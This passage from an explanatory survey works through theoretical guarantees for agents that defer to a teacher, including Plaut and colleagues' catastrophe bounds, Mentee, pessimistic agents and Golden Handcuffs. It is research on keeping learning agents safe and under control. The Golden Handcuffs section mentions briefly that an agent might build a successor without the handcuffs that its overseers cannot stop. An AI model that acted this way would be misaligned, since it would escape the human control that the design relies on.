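where μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and π is the teacher's policy. A mistake therefore costs at most Lε, and a correct proposal costs nothing. If the learner makes at most R mistakes on average in the whole run, the expected total danger is at most

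L × ε × R.

With L = 1, ε = 0.001 and 30 mistakes, the total danger is at most 0.03. The agent's chance of surviving the run is therefore at most three percentage points lower than the chance the teacher's actions would give in the same states. This follows because the difference between two products of probabilities is at most the sum of the differences between their factors. For the logarithmic version of regret, the bound is LεR/μ₀, where μ₀ is the lowest possible chance of avoiding catastrophe at any step and must be above zero.

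The teacher's corrections change which states the agent reaches. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the bound on the learner's mistakes holds even if an opponent chooses each new state in response to everything that has happened so far.

The agent asks three kinds of questions. The coin accounts for k of them on average. The distance rule can also lead to a question when the proposal is wrong, which happens at most R times on average. Finally, the proposal may be right but have no stored question nearby. For any one action, the states of these last questions are all more than ε apart, so only a limited number fit into the space. With ε = 0.001, at most 1,000 fit on a line of length 1. A square with sides of length 1 has room for about a million. In general, the expected number of questions is of order

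k + R + |A| × Dⁿ/εⁿ,

where |A| is the number of actions, D is the largest distance between any two states the agent visits, and Dⁿ stands for its average over runs.

A two-dimensional example shows why the teacher's policy has to be in the class. If the learner made √T mistakes, ε would have to shrink faster than 1/√T for the total danger to go to zero. The term 1/ε² would then grow faster than T, so the bound would allow a question at every step.

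### From danger to lost reward

The third reduction shows that, for the same algorithm, a small total danger also means a small regret in ordinary reward, measured against the teacher starting from the same state. As in Heaven or Hell, this regret has two parts: the agent may reach worse states than the teacher, and it may take worse actions in the states it reaches.

The second part is at most the number of mistakes, because each mistake loses at most 1 point of immediate reward. If the reward itself satisfies local generalization, this part is at most the total danger.

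For the first part, Plaut and colleagues use the fact that a single run satisfies the danger bound for every definition of catastrophe that meets the assumptions. We can therefore pick any set of states for each step and define a catastrophe as the next state being outside that set. The set could contain all the safe states, or only the states in one aisle of the warehouse.

The agent and the teacher start with the same probability of being in any given set. At each step, the difference between their probabilities can grow by at most the danger of that step. If the total danger is at most R for every choice of sets, the difference never exceeds R. For example, if R is 0.03 and the teacher has a 90% chance of being in Heaven at step 500, the agent has at least an 87% chance. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, being in different states costs the agent at most R per step on average, or TR over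 the run. Adding the second part gives a regret of at most

(T + 1) × R,

if the reward satisfies local generalization, and otherwise at most TR plus the expected number of mistakes.

This argument would not work for an agent that stayed safe by doing nothing. Its chance of injury might be zero, but if the teacher would soon be in aisle 7, the agent would fail the test in which not reaching aisle 7 counts as a catastrophe.

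Local generalization now has to hold for the states that actions lead to. If the agent in state s takes the teacher's action for s′ instead of the one for s, the chance of landing in any set of states must change by at most L × ‖s − s′‖. Equally safe actions can violate this condition. At a tilt of 0.60, carrying on and stopping may be equally safe, which is enough for the danger bound. But if the state also includes the robot's position, the two actions lead to different states. A set containing the state reached by carrying on, but not the one reached by stopping, has probability 1 under one action and 0 under the other, so the inequality fails for any two states on opposite sides of the cutoff that are less than 1/L apart.

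The inequality can nearly hold if the teacher switches between actions with similar and somewhat random effects, such as two neighbouring brake settings on a rough road. If the switch changes the probabilities by up to 0.01, each mistake near the switching point can add another 0.01 to the loss. A designer could also describe the states differently, so that those just above and below the cutoff are far apart, but this requires knowing the cutoff in advance.

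### The final bounds

Theorem 6 in the 2025 paper combines the first two reductions, with

k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)).

For a policy class of VC dimension d and σ-smooth inputs, the total danger is of order

L × T^(−1/(2n+2)) × (d ln T + 1/σ),

and the expected number of questions is of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ).

Theorem 10 adds the third reduction. In an MDP where some mistakes are irreversible, the same algorithm has a regret of order

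L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d ln T + 1/σ),

with the same bound on the number of questions. If the class has finite Littlestone dimension d, both theorems hold without the 1/σ terms, even if an opponent chooses the inputs.

The danger goes to zero as T grows, while the regret and the number of questions are both sublinear. The exponents can be derived by ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner makes T/k = T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes. Multiplying this by ε gives a danger of T^(−1/(2n+2)), and multiplying the danger by T gives the regret. The table shows these quantities for a run of a million steps. The regret is on the same scale as the number of questions.

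| Dimension n | ε | Mistakes | Questions | Total danger | Run length at which questions fall to 1% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32 | 31,600 | 0.03 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.28 | 1.9 | 534,000 | 0.53 | 10⁴⁴ |

With ten measurements, the agent asks the teacher on more than half of its steps. At a million steps per second, a run of 10⁴⁴ steps would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years.

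The constants and logarithms also weaken the bound. For the warehouse robot with L = 1, they raise the number of mistakes allowed from 32 to about 700, so the total danger could be 0.7 instead of 0.03. Regret could reach 700,000 points in a million steps, so the bound guarantees very little.

A designer can do better by choosing k and ε for the actual run, since the first two reductions hold for other values too. The next table applies the same formulas to the robot, still with a million steps. Its first row uses the values from Theorem 6.

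| k | ε | Mistakes, at most | Total danger, at most | Questions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31,600 | 0.001 | 700 | 0.7 | 33,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 2,200 | 0.22 | 22,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 230 | 0.023 | 110,000 |

The second row has less danger and fewer questions than the first, although it allows three times as many mistakes, because each mistake is only a tenth as harmful. In general, k = T^(2n/(2n+1)) and ε = T^(−2/(2n+1)) give slightly better exponents than Theorem 6. The improvement is small in high dimensions: for n = 10, the question scale falls only from 534,000 to 518,000. Plaut and colleagues say they accepted slightly looser bounds to keep the formulas readable.

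The bounds also depend on the scale of the measurements. With ten readings that each range from 0 to 1, the largest possible distance between two states is √10, or about 3.16, so Dⁿ is 100,000. This factor alone makes the bound on questions useless for any realistic run. Dividing all the readings by √10 reduces Dⁿ to 1 but multiplies L, and therefore the danger bound, by only about 3.16. The designer should therefore choose ε relative to the range of the states.

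### Why the agent must know the length of the run

Both k and ε depend on T, but Plaut and colleagues write that a standard technique, the doubling trick, removes the need to know T in advance. The agent runs the algorithm for, say, 1,000 steps, then restarts it for 2,000, then 4,000, and so on.

This preserves the growth rate of the number of questions, but it can't make the total danger go to zero. An agent that doesn't know T behaves the same way in its first 1,000 steps whether the run lasts a thousand steps or a billion. If it has a 1% chance of falling into a trap in those steps and the teacher has none, later caution can't remove that risk. Its regret can then be at least about 1% of T, which grows linearly with T. The designer can make this share as small as they like by lengthening the first phase, which requires more questions early on, but it doesn't shrink as the run gets longer.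 Someone who needs the guarantee in Theorem 10 should therefore set T to the longest run the agent might have.

### What the 2024 paper had already proved

Plaut and colleagues introduced the distance rule in a 2024 paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, and used it to prove that an agent can avoid catastrophe while asking sublinearly many questions. They didn't cover ordinary reward or compare the agent's states with those the teacher would have reached, but the third reduction does both.

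The earlier proof also applied to only one learner, a variant of a standard algorithm called Hedge. Like the learner described above, Hedge gives each policy in a cover a weight and lowers that weight when the policy predicts wrongly. The 2025 proof works for any learner with a suitable bound.

The new proof also gives a smaller bound on mistakes for the same rate of random questions. Let p be the probability of asking at random, and N the number of policies in the cover. The 2024 analysis limits the learner's mistakes, beyond those of the best policy in the cover, to 2 ln N/p². The first reduction gives a bound of about 1.58 × ln N/p if the cover contains the teacher's policy. For an agent that asks at random on 1% of its steps, the factor multiplying ln N falls from 20,000 to about 158.

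In the 2024 version, a one-dimensional run of a million steps needs on the order of 100,000 questions for a danger of about 0.01. The settings in Theorem 6 need 31,600 questions but allow a danger of 0.03. With k = 10,000 and ε = 0.0001, the new analysis gives a danger of 0.01 with 10,000 questions. All these figures again leave out constants and logarithms.

### Where the assumptions may fail

Plaut and colleagues published the 2025 paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. It contains no experiments, and they write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

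They attribute the slow rates partly to the number of questions needed to cover a space of many dimensions. The same difficulty arises when every mistake is recoverable. They point out that a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko for that case, in infinite state spaces, has the same exponent, (2n+1)/(2n+2). A designer can sometimes reduce the number of dimensions, n, by leaving out measurements that affect neither the teacher's choices nor the results of those choices.

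The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure the distance to its nearest stored question without error. Overestimating distances makes it ask too often, but underestimating them is dangerous. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the agent mistakes a state at distance 0.5 for a familiar one. If the learner's proposal is wrong there, the loss can be 0.5 × L, as much as from 500 ordinary mistakes. The learner is also most likely to be wrong in states unlike any it has seen, so the two errors tend to occur together. Detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is an unsolved problem for trained neural networks.

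The danger bound can grow with the length of the run if the policy class doesn't quite contain the teacher's policy. Suppose even the best policy in the class disagrees with the teacher on one step in 1,000, in states that the agent treats as familiar. In one dimension, a run of a million steps then has 1,000 unavoidable mistakes, and with ε = 0.001 and L = 1 the danger bound is already 1. For a run of 100 million steps, ε falls to 0.0001 but the number of mistakes rises to 100,000, so the bound becomes 10. A still smaller ε could prevent this growth, but the number of questions would then have to grow in proportion to T. A teacher who answers inconsistently causes the same problem.

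A larger policy class reduces this risk but requires much more computation. For VC dimension d and T steps, the proof uses a cover of up to (41T)^d policies, and the learner updates a weight for each of them after every random question. With a million steps, the cover can contain up to 41 million policies for d = 1, about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ for d = 2 and about 10³⁸ for d = 5. Some existing algorithms avoid writing out the cover, and Plaut and colleagues suggest adapting them.

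The theorems are also stated for two actions. With more than two, the agent can run one learner per action, each predicting whether the teacher would choose that action. The learners' bounds add up, so with five actions the total is about five times the bound for one learner.

### Starting from recorded data

The agent starts with no stored questions and learns only by asking. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving it recordings of the teacher's decisions instead. They expect this to remove the need to cover the whole space with questions and to improve the bounds considerably, but they don't prove a bound for this approach. The recordings need only states and the teacher's actions, since the algorithm doesn't use rewards.

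The designer could first fill the distance rule's store with the recordings. With the values from Theorem 6 and a million steps, the distance rule accounts for about 1,000 questions in one dimension, 10,000 in two and 285,000 in ten. The coin accounts for 31,600 in one dimension, 100,000 in two and 534,000 in ten. Even a perfectly filled store would therefore eliminate only about 3% of the questions in one dimension and 9% in two.

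To save more, the designer also has to train the learner on the recordings. By a standard result in learning theory, a policy from the class that agrees with m independent recorded decisions is wrong on about d × (ln m)/m of similar states, ignoring constants. With d = 1 and 100,000 recordings, this is about 115 mistakes in a million steps. If the agent's states are only σ-smooth relative to the recorded ones, the number can be 1/σ times as large, or about 1,150 for σ = 0.1.

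High dimension remains a problem even with recordings. In two dimensions, a million evenly spaced recordings form a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, so every state is within 0.001 of one of them. In ten dimensions, a grid of a million recordings has only about four values for each measurement. Recordings help much more if the agent's states stay within a small part of the space, as they may when a vehicle drives the same route every day.

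A careful driver's recordings will contain few skids, so an agent that starts to skid will find no stored decision from a similar state and will correctly ask for help. Recordings from several drivers are riskier, because the distance rule accepts any action that one of them took in a similar state, such as overtaking on a blind bend.

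## Deferring in environments without known structure

Kosoy's agent needs a finite list of environments, each with finitely many states, and the distance rule needs a way to measure how similar two states are. A program that handles a company's sales by email has neither, because a client's next reply may depend on a remark from two years ago, and nobody knows in advance which remarks will matter.

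Some agents treat the whole history of actions, observations and rewards as the current situation, so no situation ever comes up twice. They assume only that the true environment is on a countable list of models.

### A weighted mixture of models

A model ν gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, for any history and any action. The agent starts by giving each model a positive weight w_ν, and the weights add up to at most 1. Its own prediction is a weighted average, known as the mixture:

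ξ = Σ w_ν × ν.

Suppose one model has weight 0.9 and gives a 20% chance that a door is locked, while another has weight 0.1 and gives an 80% chance. The mixture gives 26%. If the door turns out to be locked, Bayes' rule raises the second model's weight from 0.1 to 0.31.

The list can include every environment a computer program could simulate. A common choice is to give a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n), so a 20-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a million.

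An agent with such a list quickly learns what its own behaviour leads to. Ebtekar and Cohen rely on a standard result that bounds its prediction errors. The prediction error at a step is the largest difference between the probabilities that the mixture and the true environment give to any event at that step. If the true environment has weight w, the expected sum of squared errors over an infinite run is at most ln(1/w). For a weight of one in a million, this is 13.8, so the agent can expect at most about 1,380 steps with an error of 0.1 or more. Errors about the distant future can last longer. If two equally likely models differ only in what happens at step 1,000, the agent cannot tell them apart before then.

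The result covers only predictions about the actions the agent actually takes. An agent that never opens a door may be wrong forever about what is behind it. Opening the door could be fatal, so Mentee and its two successors leave such experiments to a teacher.

All these agents are idealized, because planning alone requires an enormous amount of computation. To estimate a value to within 0.01 with γ = 0.99, Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for their agent looks 459 steps ahead. With four actions and four possible outcomes for each, there are more than 10⁵⁵² possible continuations. When the mixture includes all programs, some of them run forever without producing their next prediction, and no general method can identify them. A computer can therefore only approximate the mixture, with an unknown error.

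### Mentee asks when it expects to learn

Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee to defer when it expects to learn something by doing so. It keeps weights on possible teacher policies as well as on environments, and it updates the weights on teacher policies only when it defers.

Information gain measures how much an observation changes these weights. Suppose the agent thinks the teacher is equally likely to always turn left or always turn right. Watching one turn then yields 1 bit. If the agent is already 99% sure of left, it can expect to gain only about 0.08 bits.

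Let G(m, k) be the information that the agent expected, k steps ago, to gain by deferring for m steps in a row. It defers with probability

Σ 1/(m²(m+1)) × min{1, η × G(m, k)/m},

where the sum runs over every m from 1 upwards and every k from 0 to m − 1. The designer chooses η, and a larger η means more questions. The first factor keeps the total at or below 1. It gives half of the weight to single steps, a sixth to pairs of steps, and less to longer periods.

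The longer periods are included because some facts take many steps to discover, such as what lies at the end of a corridor. The agent never commits to deferring for the whole period. But it keeps counting an expected gain for m steps after estimating it, so it has some chance of following the teacher to the end of the corridor.

A simple schedule would not be enough here. Suppose the agent deferred with probability 1/t at step t, and some feature of the environment appeared only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Over an infinite run, the agent would defer at those steps only twice on average, and might never understand the feature.

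Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero and in the long run its value is at least what the teacher's would be from the same position. The theorems give no rate of convergence. They require the initial weights to have finite entropy, which means the agent is missing only a finite amount of information.

The proof relies on this requirement. If the agent kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, it would have to keep expecting to gain more than some fixed amount of information. Each time, it would have a fixed minimum chance of deferring for long enough to learn that much, so it would learn an infinite amount in total. This is impossible because the agent has only a finite amount left to learn. For example, if an agent is 20 bits short of certainty and each completed period of deferring yields at least 0.01 bits on average,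 it can complete at most 2,000 of them.

Once the agent has almost nothing left to learn from the teacher, its estimate of the teacher's value must be nearly correct. Its estimate of its own value is also nearly correct, because it sees the results of its own behaviour. The agent always follows the policy with the highest estimated value, so the teacher's true value cannot stay 0.1 higher than the agent's. If it did, at least one of the two estimates would repeatedly have to be wrong by 0.05 or more.

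Cohen and colleagues also tested an approximation of Mentee that planned six steps ahead in a 10 × 10 grid. Some cells gave rewards, and a fifth of the cells were traps, where an agent lost 30 points per step forever. The teacher knew where the traps were, avoided them, and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its teacher or any of three agents that explore for themselves. Those three kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred on 6.7% of steps.

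This doesn't show that Mentee is safe in general. The guarantee is only that it explores as safely as the teacher, and it may still walk into a trap while following its own plan. In the test, all the agents initially assigned each unknown cell a 25% chance of being a trap. A trap would lose an agent 30 points per step, so even one that only maximized reward had good reason to stay out of unknown cells. If Mentee had initially assigned traps a very low probability, it might have walked into one.

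### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter make the agent cautious by changing how it plans. The designer chooses a number β between 0 and 1. The agent selects models in order of current weight, highest first, until they hold more than β of the total weight. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

Suppose four models remain, and the agent must choose between plans A and B:

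| Model | Weight | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.9 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent would choose A, which has an average value of 0.80 against 0.49 for B. With β = 0.85, the pessimistic agent considers only models 1 and 2 and also chooses A. With β = 0.95, it includes model 3 and switches to B. With β = 0.99, it includes all four models, and both plans have a worst-case value of 0, so it defers.

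The agent also defers if the teacher might do much better. At each step, it draws one environment and one teacher policy at random, according to their current weights, and calculates the value X of following that policy in that environment. It defers if X is larger than its own worst-case value Y plus a random positive number Z. If Z is uniform between 0 and 2, Y is 0.5 and X is 0.7, the chance of deferring is 10%.

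Like Mentee, this agent eventually does at least as well as its teacher, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards are always above some small positive number. The agent considers a reward of zero possible but never receives one, so it gradually rules out models that predict zero for no reason.

The safety theorem relies on a model that, for a given event E, matches the true environment until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish this model from the true environment. If it is among the models the agent considers, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then chooses another action, or defers to the teacher if every action is that bad.

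The remaining risk is that the agent leaves this model out. Let w_E be the model's initial weight. Misleading evidence can reduce the weight for a while, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/c of its initial value is at most 1/c. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is therefore at most

(1 − β)/w_E.

For w_E equal to one in a million, keeping this probability below 1% requires β = 0.99999999. An agent this pessimistic takes almost every model into account. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the teacher act alone for an initial period, which would raise the weight of the true environment and therefore of this model. If w_E rose to one in a thousand, β = 0.99999 would be enough.

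Another example shows how narrow the protection is. A teacher chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 point and tails earns half a point. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so an observer who watches for long enough will become 99% certain that the coin is biased. If the teacher made every choice, the observer would probably never become that certain.

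This is consistent with the safety theorem, even though the observer's certainty is an unprecedented event, because the theorem concerns only who takes the final step. A very pessimistic agent will probably avoid the one action that would make the observer certain, and the teacher will eventually take it. Similarly, an agent could fill a tank almost to the brim and then defer to a teacher, who adds the usual amount and makes it overflow.

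### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen obtain similar caution by widening the range of rewards that the agent's models allow. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the models also allow a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. An agent that has always received good rewards then has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new.

At step t, the agent does the following:

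1. It calculates V, the highest value it could expect under its mixture if it made all its own decisions from now on.
2. If V is −1 or lower, one of its teachers acts for this step.
3. Whatever V is, with probability t^(−1/3) the agent picks a teacher at random, who takes control for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps.
4. If no teacher is in control, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

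Let p be the probability the agent assigns to receiving −L at every step from now on. If that doesn't happen, the agent can expect at most 1, so V is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. It therefore defers whenever p is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, it defers if it assigns a probability of at least 0.2% to permanent disaster.

These safety deferrals eventually stop. If w is the weight of the true environment, the expected number of them in an infinite run is at most L × ln(1/w)/(1 − γ). With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w equal to one in a million, the bound is about 1.4 million.

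The random deferrals never stop completely, but they become rarer. The table counts only these, for γ = 0.99:

| Near step | Chance of starting a roll-out | Length of a roll-out | Average wait for the next one | Share of time with a teacher in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1% | 230 steps | 99 steps | 70% |
| 10⁹ | 0.1% | 345 steps | 999 steps | 26% |
| 10¹² | 0.01% | 461 steps | 9,999 steps | 4% |

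A billion steps take about 32 years at one step per second, and even then a teacher would be in control for a quarter of the time. The roll-outs have to be long because a teacher's plan may pay off only at the end. After 230 steps, discounting reduces the weight of all later rewards to about 10%. With γ = 0.999, the roll-outs near step 10⁶ would be ten times as long and take up 96% of the time.

### What Theorem 1 bounds

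Let g_t be the gap at step t between the value of the best teacher and the agent's own value. Both values start from the agent's own history, and g_t is 0 if the agent does better than every teacher. Only teachers whom the agent picks with a probability of at least q count. If the true environment is in the mixture and never gives a negative reward, the theorem bounds the expected value of g₁² + … + g_T² by the sum of these five terms:

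- T^(2/3) × ln T / (4(1 − γ))
- 12(L + 1)² × T^(1/3) / (1 − γ)²
- 8L(L + 1)² × ln(1/w) / (1 − γ)³
- 4(L + 2)² × T^(2/3) × ln(1/w) / q²
- 6(L + 1)² × T^(2/3)

For fixed L, γ, w and q, the sum is of order T^(2/3) ln T. Ebtekar and Cohen describe the result as regret of order T^(2/3+ε) for any small positive ε, where regret counts the steps at which the gap exceeds some fixed size. The same theorem implies that the sum of the unsquared gaps is of order T^(5/6) × √(ln T), which is still sublinear.

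The proof of the fourth term has a gap. It applies the bound of ln(1/w) to errors about events arbitrarily far ahead, although that bound holds only for the next step. The argument still works if it is restricted to events at most one roll-out ahead, but the fourth term can then be larger by roughly the length of a roll-out. The order T^(2/3) ln T stays the same.

The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two sources of loss. Suppose roll-outs start with probability t^(−a) at step t. Ignoring logarithms, the agent then spends about T^(1−a) steps under a teacher's control. An error about what a teacher would achieve affects the agent's predictions about its own future only in proportion to the chance that this teacher takes over. Rarer roll-outs therefore let larger errors go unnoticed, and the squared errors can add up to about T^(2a). The two losses are equal when a is 1/3, which makes each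 about T^(2/3).

The constants make the theorem uninformative for any realistic run. With a single teacher, L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w = 10⁻⁶, the bound exceeds T until T is about 2 × 10²³. Since no squared gap can exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing before then.

A fixed schedule can also neglect rare features of the environment, a weakness that Mentee's rule avoids. If a feature appears only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, roll-outs will start at those steps at most about five times on average in an infinite run. This is consistent with Theorem 1, whose bound allows large gaps at a small share of the steps.

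### Stopping complexity

The safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs uses stopping complexity to measure how new a situation is. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts at exactly that moment. When the pressure in a tank passes 10 bar for the first time, a short program such as "halt when the pressure first exceeds 10 bar" is enough. At an uneventful moment, the shortest program may have to spell out a long step number.

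Most moments cannot be new in this sense. Suppose we choose a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The probabilities that it halts at each moment of a given history add up to less than 1, so fewer than 1,000 moments can have a probability of 0.001 or more. But a short program can also halt at a round-numbered step, such as step one million, so the agent may defer there for no useful reason.

For every program that halts at the present moment, the mixture includes environments that are consistent with the history, behaving normally up to now, but give −L from now on. If short programs halt now, these environments have enough weight to push V to −1 or below, and the agent defers. The same reasoning applies to the moment just after an action, so the agent also avoids actions that would lead to a moment when short programs halt.

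Corollary 6 applies this to any event that a program could recognise from the history and the latest action. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event. If

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

the agent never causes the event on its own until one of its teachers has caused it. C is a constant that depends on the programming language and not on the event or the environment. Ebtekar and Cohen don't give a value for it, so a designer can't calculate how large L must be. Every additional bit in the description doubles the required L, and an event that takes 10 more bits to describe requires an L about 1,000 times as large.

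A larger L also extends the protection beyond the first occurrence. The agent can cause the nth occurrence only if n × (log₂(n + 1))² is greater than L/2^(K + C). If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the agent can't cause an occurrence until teachers have caused 36. So with a large enough L, one careless teacher doesn't immediately remove all protection.

Unlike the guarantee for the pessimistic agent, this one holds with certainty and doesn't get worse if the environment is complicated. In both designs, however, the agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If curing a certain disease would be a simple event that no teacher has ever brought about, an agent with a large enough L will not bring it about either.

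Ebtekar and Cohen point out another gap. The agent might build a successor that doesn't have the handcuffs. A teacher who then takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

### Imitating a teacher without rewards

An agent that only has to imitate its teacher doesn't need a model of the environment. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that keeps weights on a countable list of possible teacher policies and learns only from the teacher's answers. The teacher's choices may be random and may depend on the whole history.

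The agent ranks the policies by their current weight. It considers a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. For each action, the agent then uses the lowest probability that any of these policies gives.

Suppose the agent takes two policies seriously. One turns left with probability 70% and right with probability 30%, and the other turns each way with probability 50%. The agent turns left with probability 50%, turns right with probability 30%, and asks the teacher with the remaining 20%. If one policy always turned left and the other always turned right, the agent would always ask.

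Let θ_t be the probability of asking at step t, |A| the number of actions and w the initial weight of the teacher's true policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that, over an infinite run,

expected value of Σ θ_t³ ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12)/α³.

If S is the right-hand side, the expected number of questions in T steps is at most S^(1/3) × T^(2/3), which is sublinear in T. But S can be about 5 × 10¹⁵, as it is with two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, and the bound does not rule out a question at every step until T exceeds S.

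The designer can't raise α freely, because the agent must keep considering the true policy, and the probability that it ever stops is at most α/w, which is 1% in this example. Here too, the teacher can raise w by acting alone at first, unless most of the policies on the list behave alike during that period.

As long as the agent considers the true policy plausible, it never picks an action itself with higher probability than the teacher would. With probability θ_t it asks the teacher to pick instead, so the total probability of an action is at most 1 + θ_t times the teacher's own probability of taking it. An action that the teacher never takes therefore has probability zero.

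For actions and events that are merely unlikely, these factors can build up over a run. Another theorem shows that events that would be extremely unlikely under the teacher stay unlikely under the agent, but the bound is weak. With the values above and a run of 1,000 steps, the bound on an event's probability falls below 1 only if its probability under the teacher is less than one in a number with about seven million digits. The theorem also assumes that nobody reacts differently to an action because the agent chose it, so it would not apply if a client ignored messages from a machine.

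The agent did far better in a simulation than the bounds would suggest. With the simulation's α of 10^(−14), S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The task was to act as a travel agent and choose four yes-or-no features of a restaurant for each of three clients. Each feature had one of three possible probabilities, so there were 3¹², or about 530,000, possible teacher policies. A client would leave if they had strong evidence that the recommendations no longer matched their tastes. In 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the agent asked an average of 487 questions over 20 runs, and no client left.

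The test doesn't show what happens if the true policy is missing from the list. Cohen and colleagues consider it unrealistic in many settings to assume that the list contains an exact model of the teacher, and they leave approximate models to later work. They also offer no general method for estimating w, which the designer needs to choose α.

### When the agent has already ruined its prospects

The performance guarantees for Mentee, the pessimistic agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent all start from the agent's own history, so an agent in Hell still satisfies them. A critic could object that the guarantees do not cover the mistakes the teacher is supposed to prevent.

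The objection is correct for Mentee, since no theorem limits the damage it may do while following its own plan. The defence of the other two is that their safety theorems keep them from entering Hell, if entering it is a simple enough event and no teacher ever does it.

This defence works better when the difference between a fatal action and a harmless one is simple to describe. Suppose a workshop manager sometimes sells an old machine, but only when a replacement is on order. An agent that learns from this manager might try to sell the only machine with no replacement coming. The manager has sold machines before, but never without a replacement on order. Because a sale without a replacement on order is simple to describe, a large enough L would prevent it. If the manager's reasons depended on dozens of details about customers and suppliers, the required L could be astronomically large.

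Combining the two kinds of theorem also doesn't give a regret bound that covers losses from the first step. Cohen and Hutter write that traps make such bounds impossible in general environments, and that nobody knows the strongest guarantee an agent could have there. Kosoy's bound and the 2025 bound of Plaut and colleagues do cover every loss from the first step, however complicated its cause, but they need much stronger assumptions about the environment. A designer who relies on the safety theorems instead must argue that every way of ruining the task is simple to describe, and must trust the teachers to avoid all of them, even when they take over in a situation the agent created.

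## How much experience a teacher saves when mistakes can be undone

Even when an agent can learn safely by itself, because someone resets it or it can always recover, a teacher may save it a great deal of practice. Suppose an agent must get through a chain of 20 states. In each state, one of two actions moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start. An agent that chooses at random has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of getting through on each attempt, so it needs about a million attempts on average. If a teacher tells it the right action in each of the 20 states, it gets through on the first attempt.

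This comparison exaggerates the teacher's value, because an agent that remembers which action sent it back from which state does much better than blind search. It gets through after at most 20 restarts. But if the agent can't tell which of its choices was wrong, as with a lock that opens only when all 20 switches are in the right position, even a systematic search takes about half a million attempts on average. How much practice a teacher saves therefore depends on how much the agent can learn from its own failures.

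### Advisers of unknown quality

An agent may have many sources of advice without knowing which are good. The theory of prediction with expert advice covers the simplest case. In each of T rounds, each of N advisers recommends an action and the agent chooses one. It then sees the loss, between 0 and 1, that each recommendation would have led to.

The weighted voting that Plaut and colleagues' learner applies to policies also works for advisers. Every adviser starts with weight 1, and the agent again picks at random in proportion to the weights. After each round, it multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small number. Let L be the agent's expected total loss and L* the best adviser's. The agent does badly only when advisers with a lot of weight do badly, and this shrinks the total weight. By the end, the total is at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). It is also at least e^(−ηL*), which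 is the best adviser's own weight. Comparing the two gives

L − L* ≤ ln N/η + ηT/8,

and the best choice of η makes the right side √(T ln N/2). With 100 advisers and 10,000 rounds, the agent loses at most about 152 points more than the best adviser. With 10,000 advisers, the figure is only 215.

Reinforcement learning violates two assumptions of this result, because the agent sees only the rewards of the policy it follows and its actions affect which states come next. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice* (Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill, 2013) extended the idea to this setting. Its agent receives m policies, perhaps from m advisers, and tries to do nearly as well as the best of them in an unknown MDP.

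For each policy, the agent keeps an optimistic estimate of its reward, equal to the average so far plus a margin for chance. It runs the policy with the highest estimate until that policy's total steps have doubled. If the rewards fall too far below the estimate, it stops early and sets the policy aside for a while. The regret against the best of the m policies is of order √(Tm) + m, up to logarithmic factors.

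The number of states doesn't appear in this bound. UCRL2, a standard algorithm that learns without advice, has a regret bound of order |S| × √(|A|T), where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 1,000 states, four actions and a million steps, that is 2 million points, more than the agent could earn. With four advised policies, √(Tm) is 2,000. However, the constants in the bound for advised policies are large, and for four policies and 95% confidence, the full bound exceeds T until the run is about 50 million steps long.

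In a test, the algorithm did better than this suggests. Azar and colleagues gave it four policies, one of them optimal, in grid worlds of different sizes. Over 100,000 steps, its average loss per step hardly changed with the size of the world, while UCRL2's grew. A third algorithm, which received complete models of the four candidate worlds, did better than the first in small worlds but worse in larger ones.

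An agent that follows advisers has to run their policies and compare the rewards to find out which adviser is good. An agent that defers to a teacher can learn from the teacher's choice before it has seen any reward, because it assumes something about the teacher's quality. Unlike questions to a teacher, the advisers' recommendations carry no penalty, so the bound doesn't count them, but the agent loses reward whenever it tries a bad policy. Azar and colleagues therefore assume that the best policy earns the same long-run average reward from every state, so that it can make up for whatever the other policies did before it.

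### How copying errors compound

With a single good teacher, the simplest method is behaviour cloning, which means recording what the teacher does and training a policy to predict it. The agent asks no questions, and the teacher doesn't need to be present while it learns.

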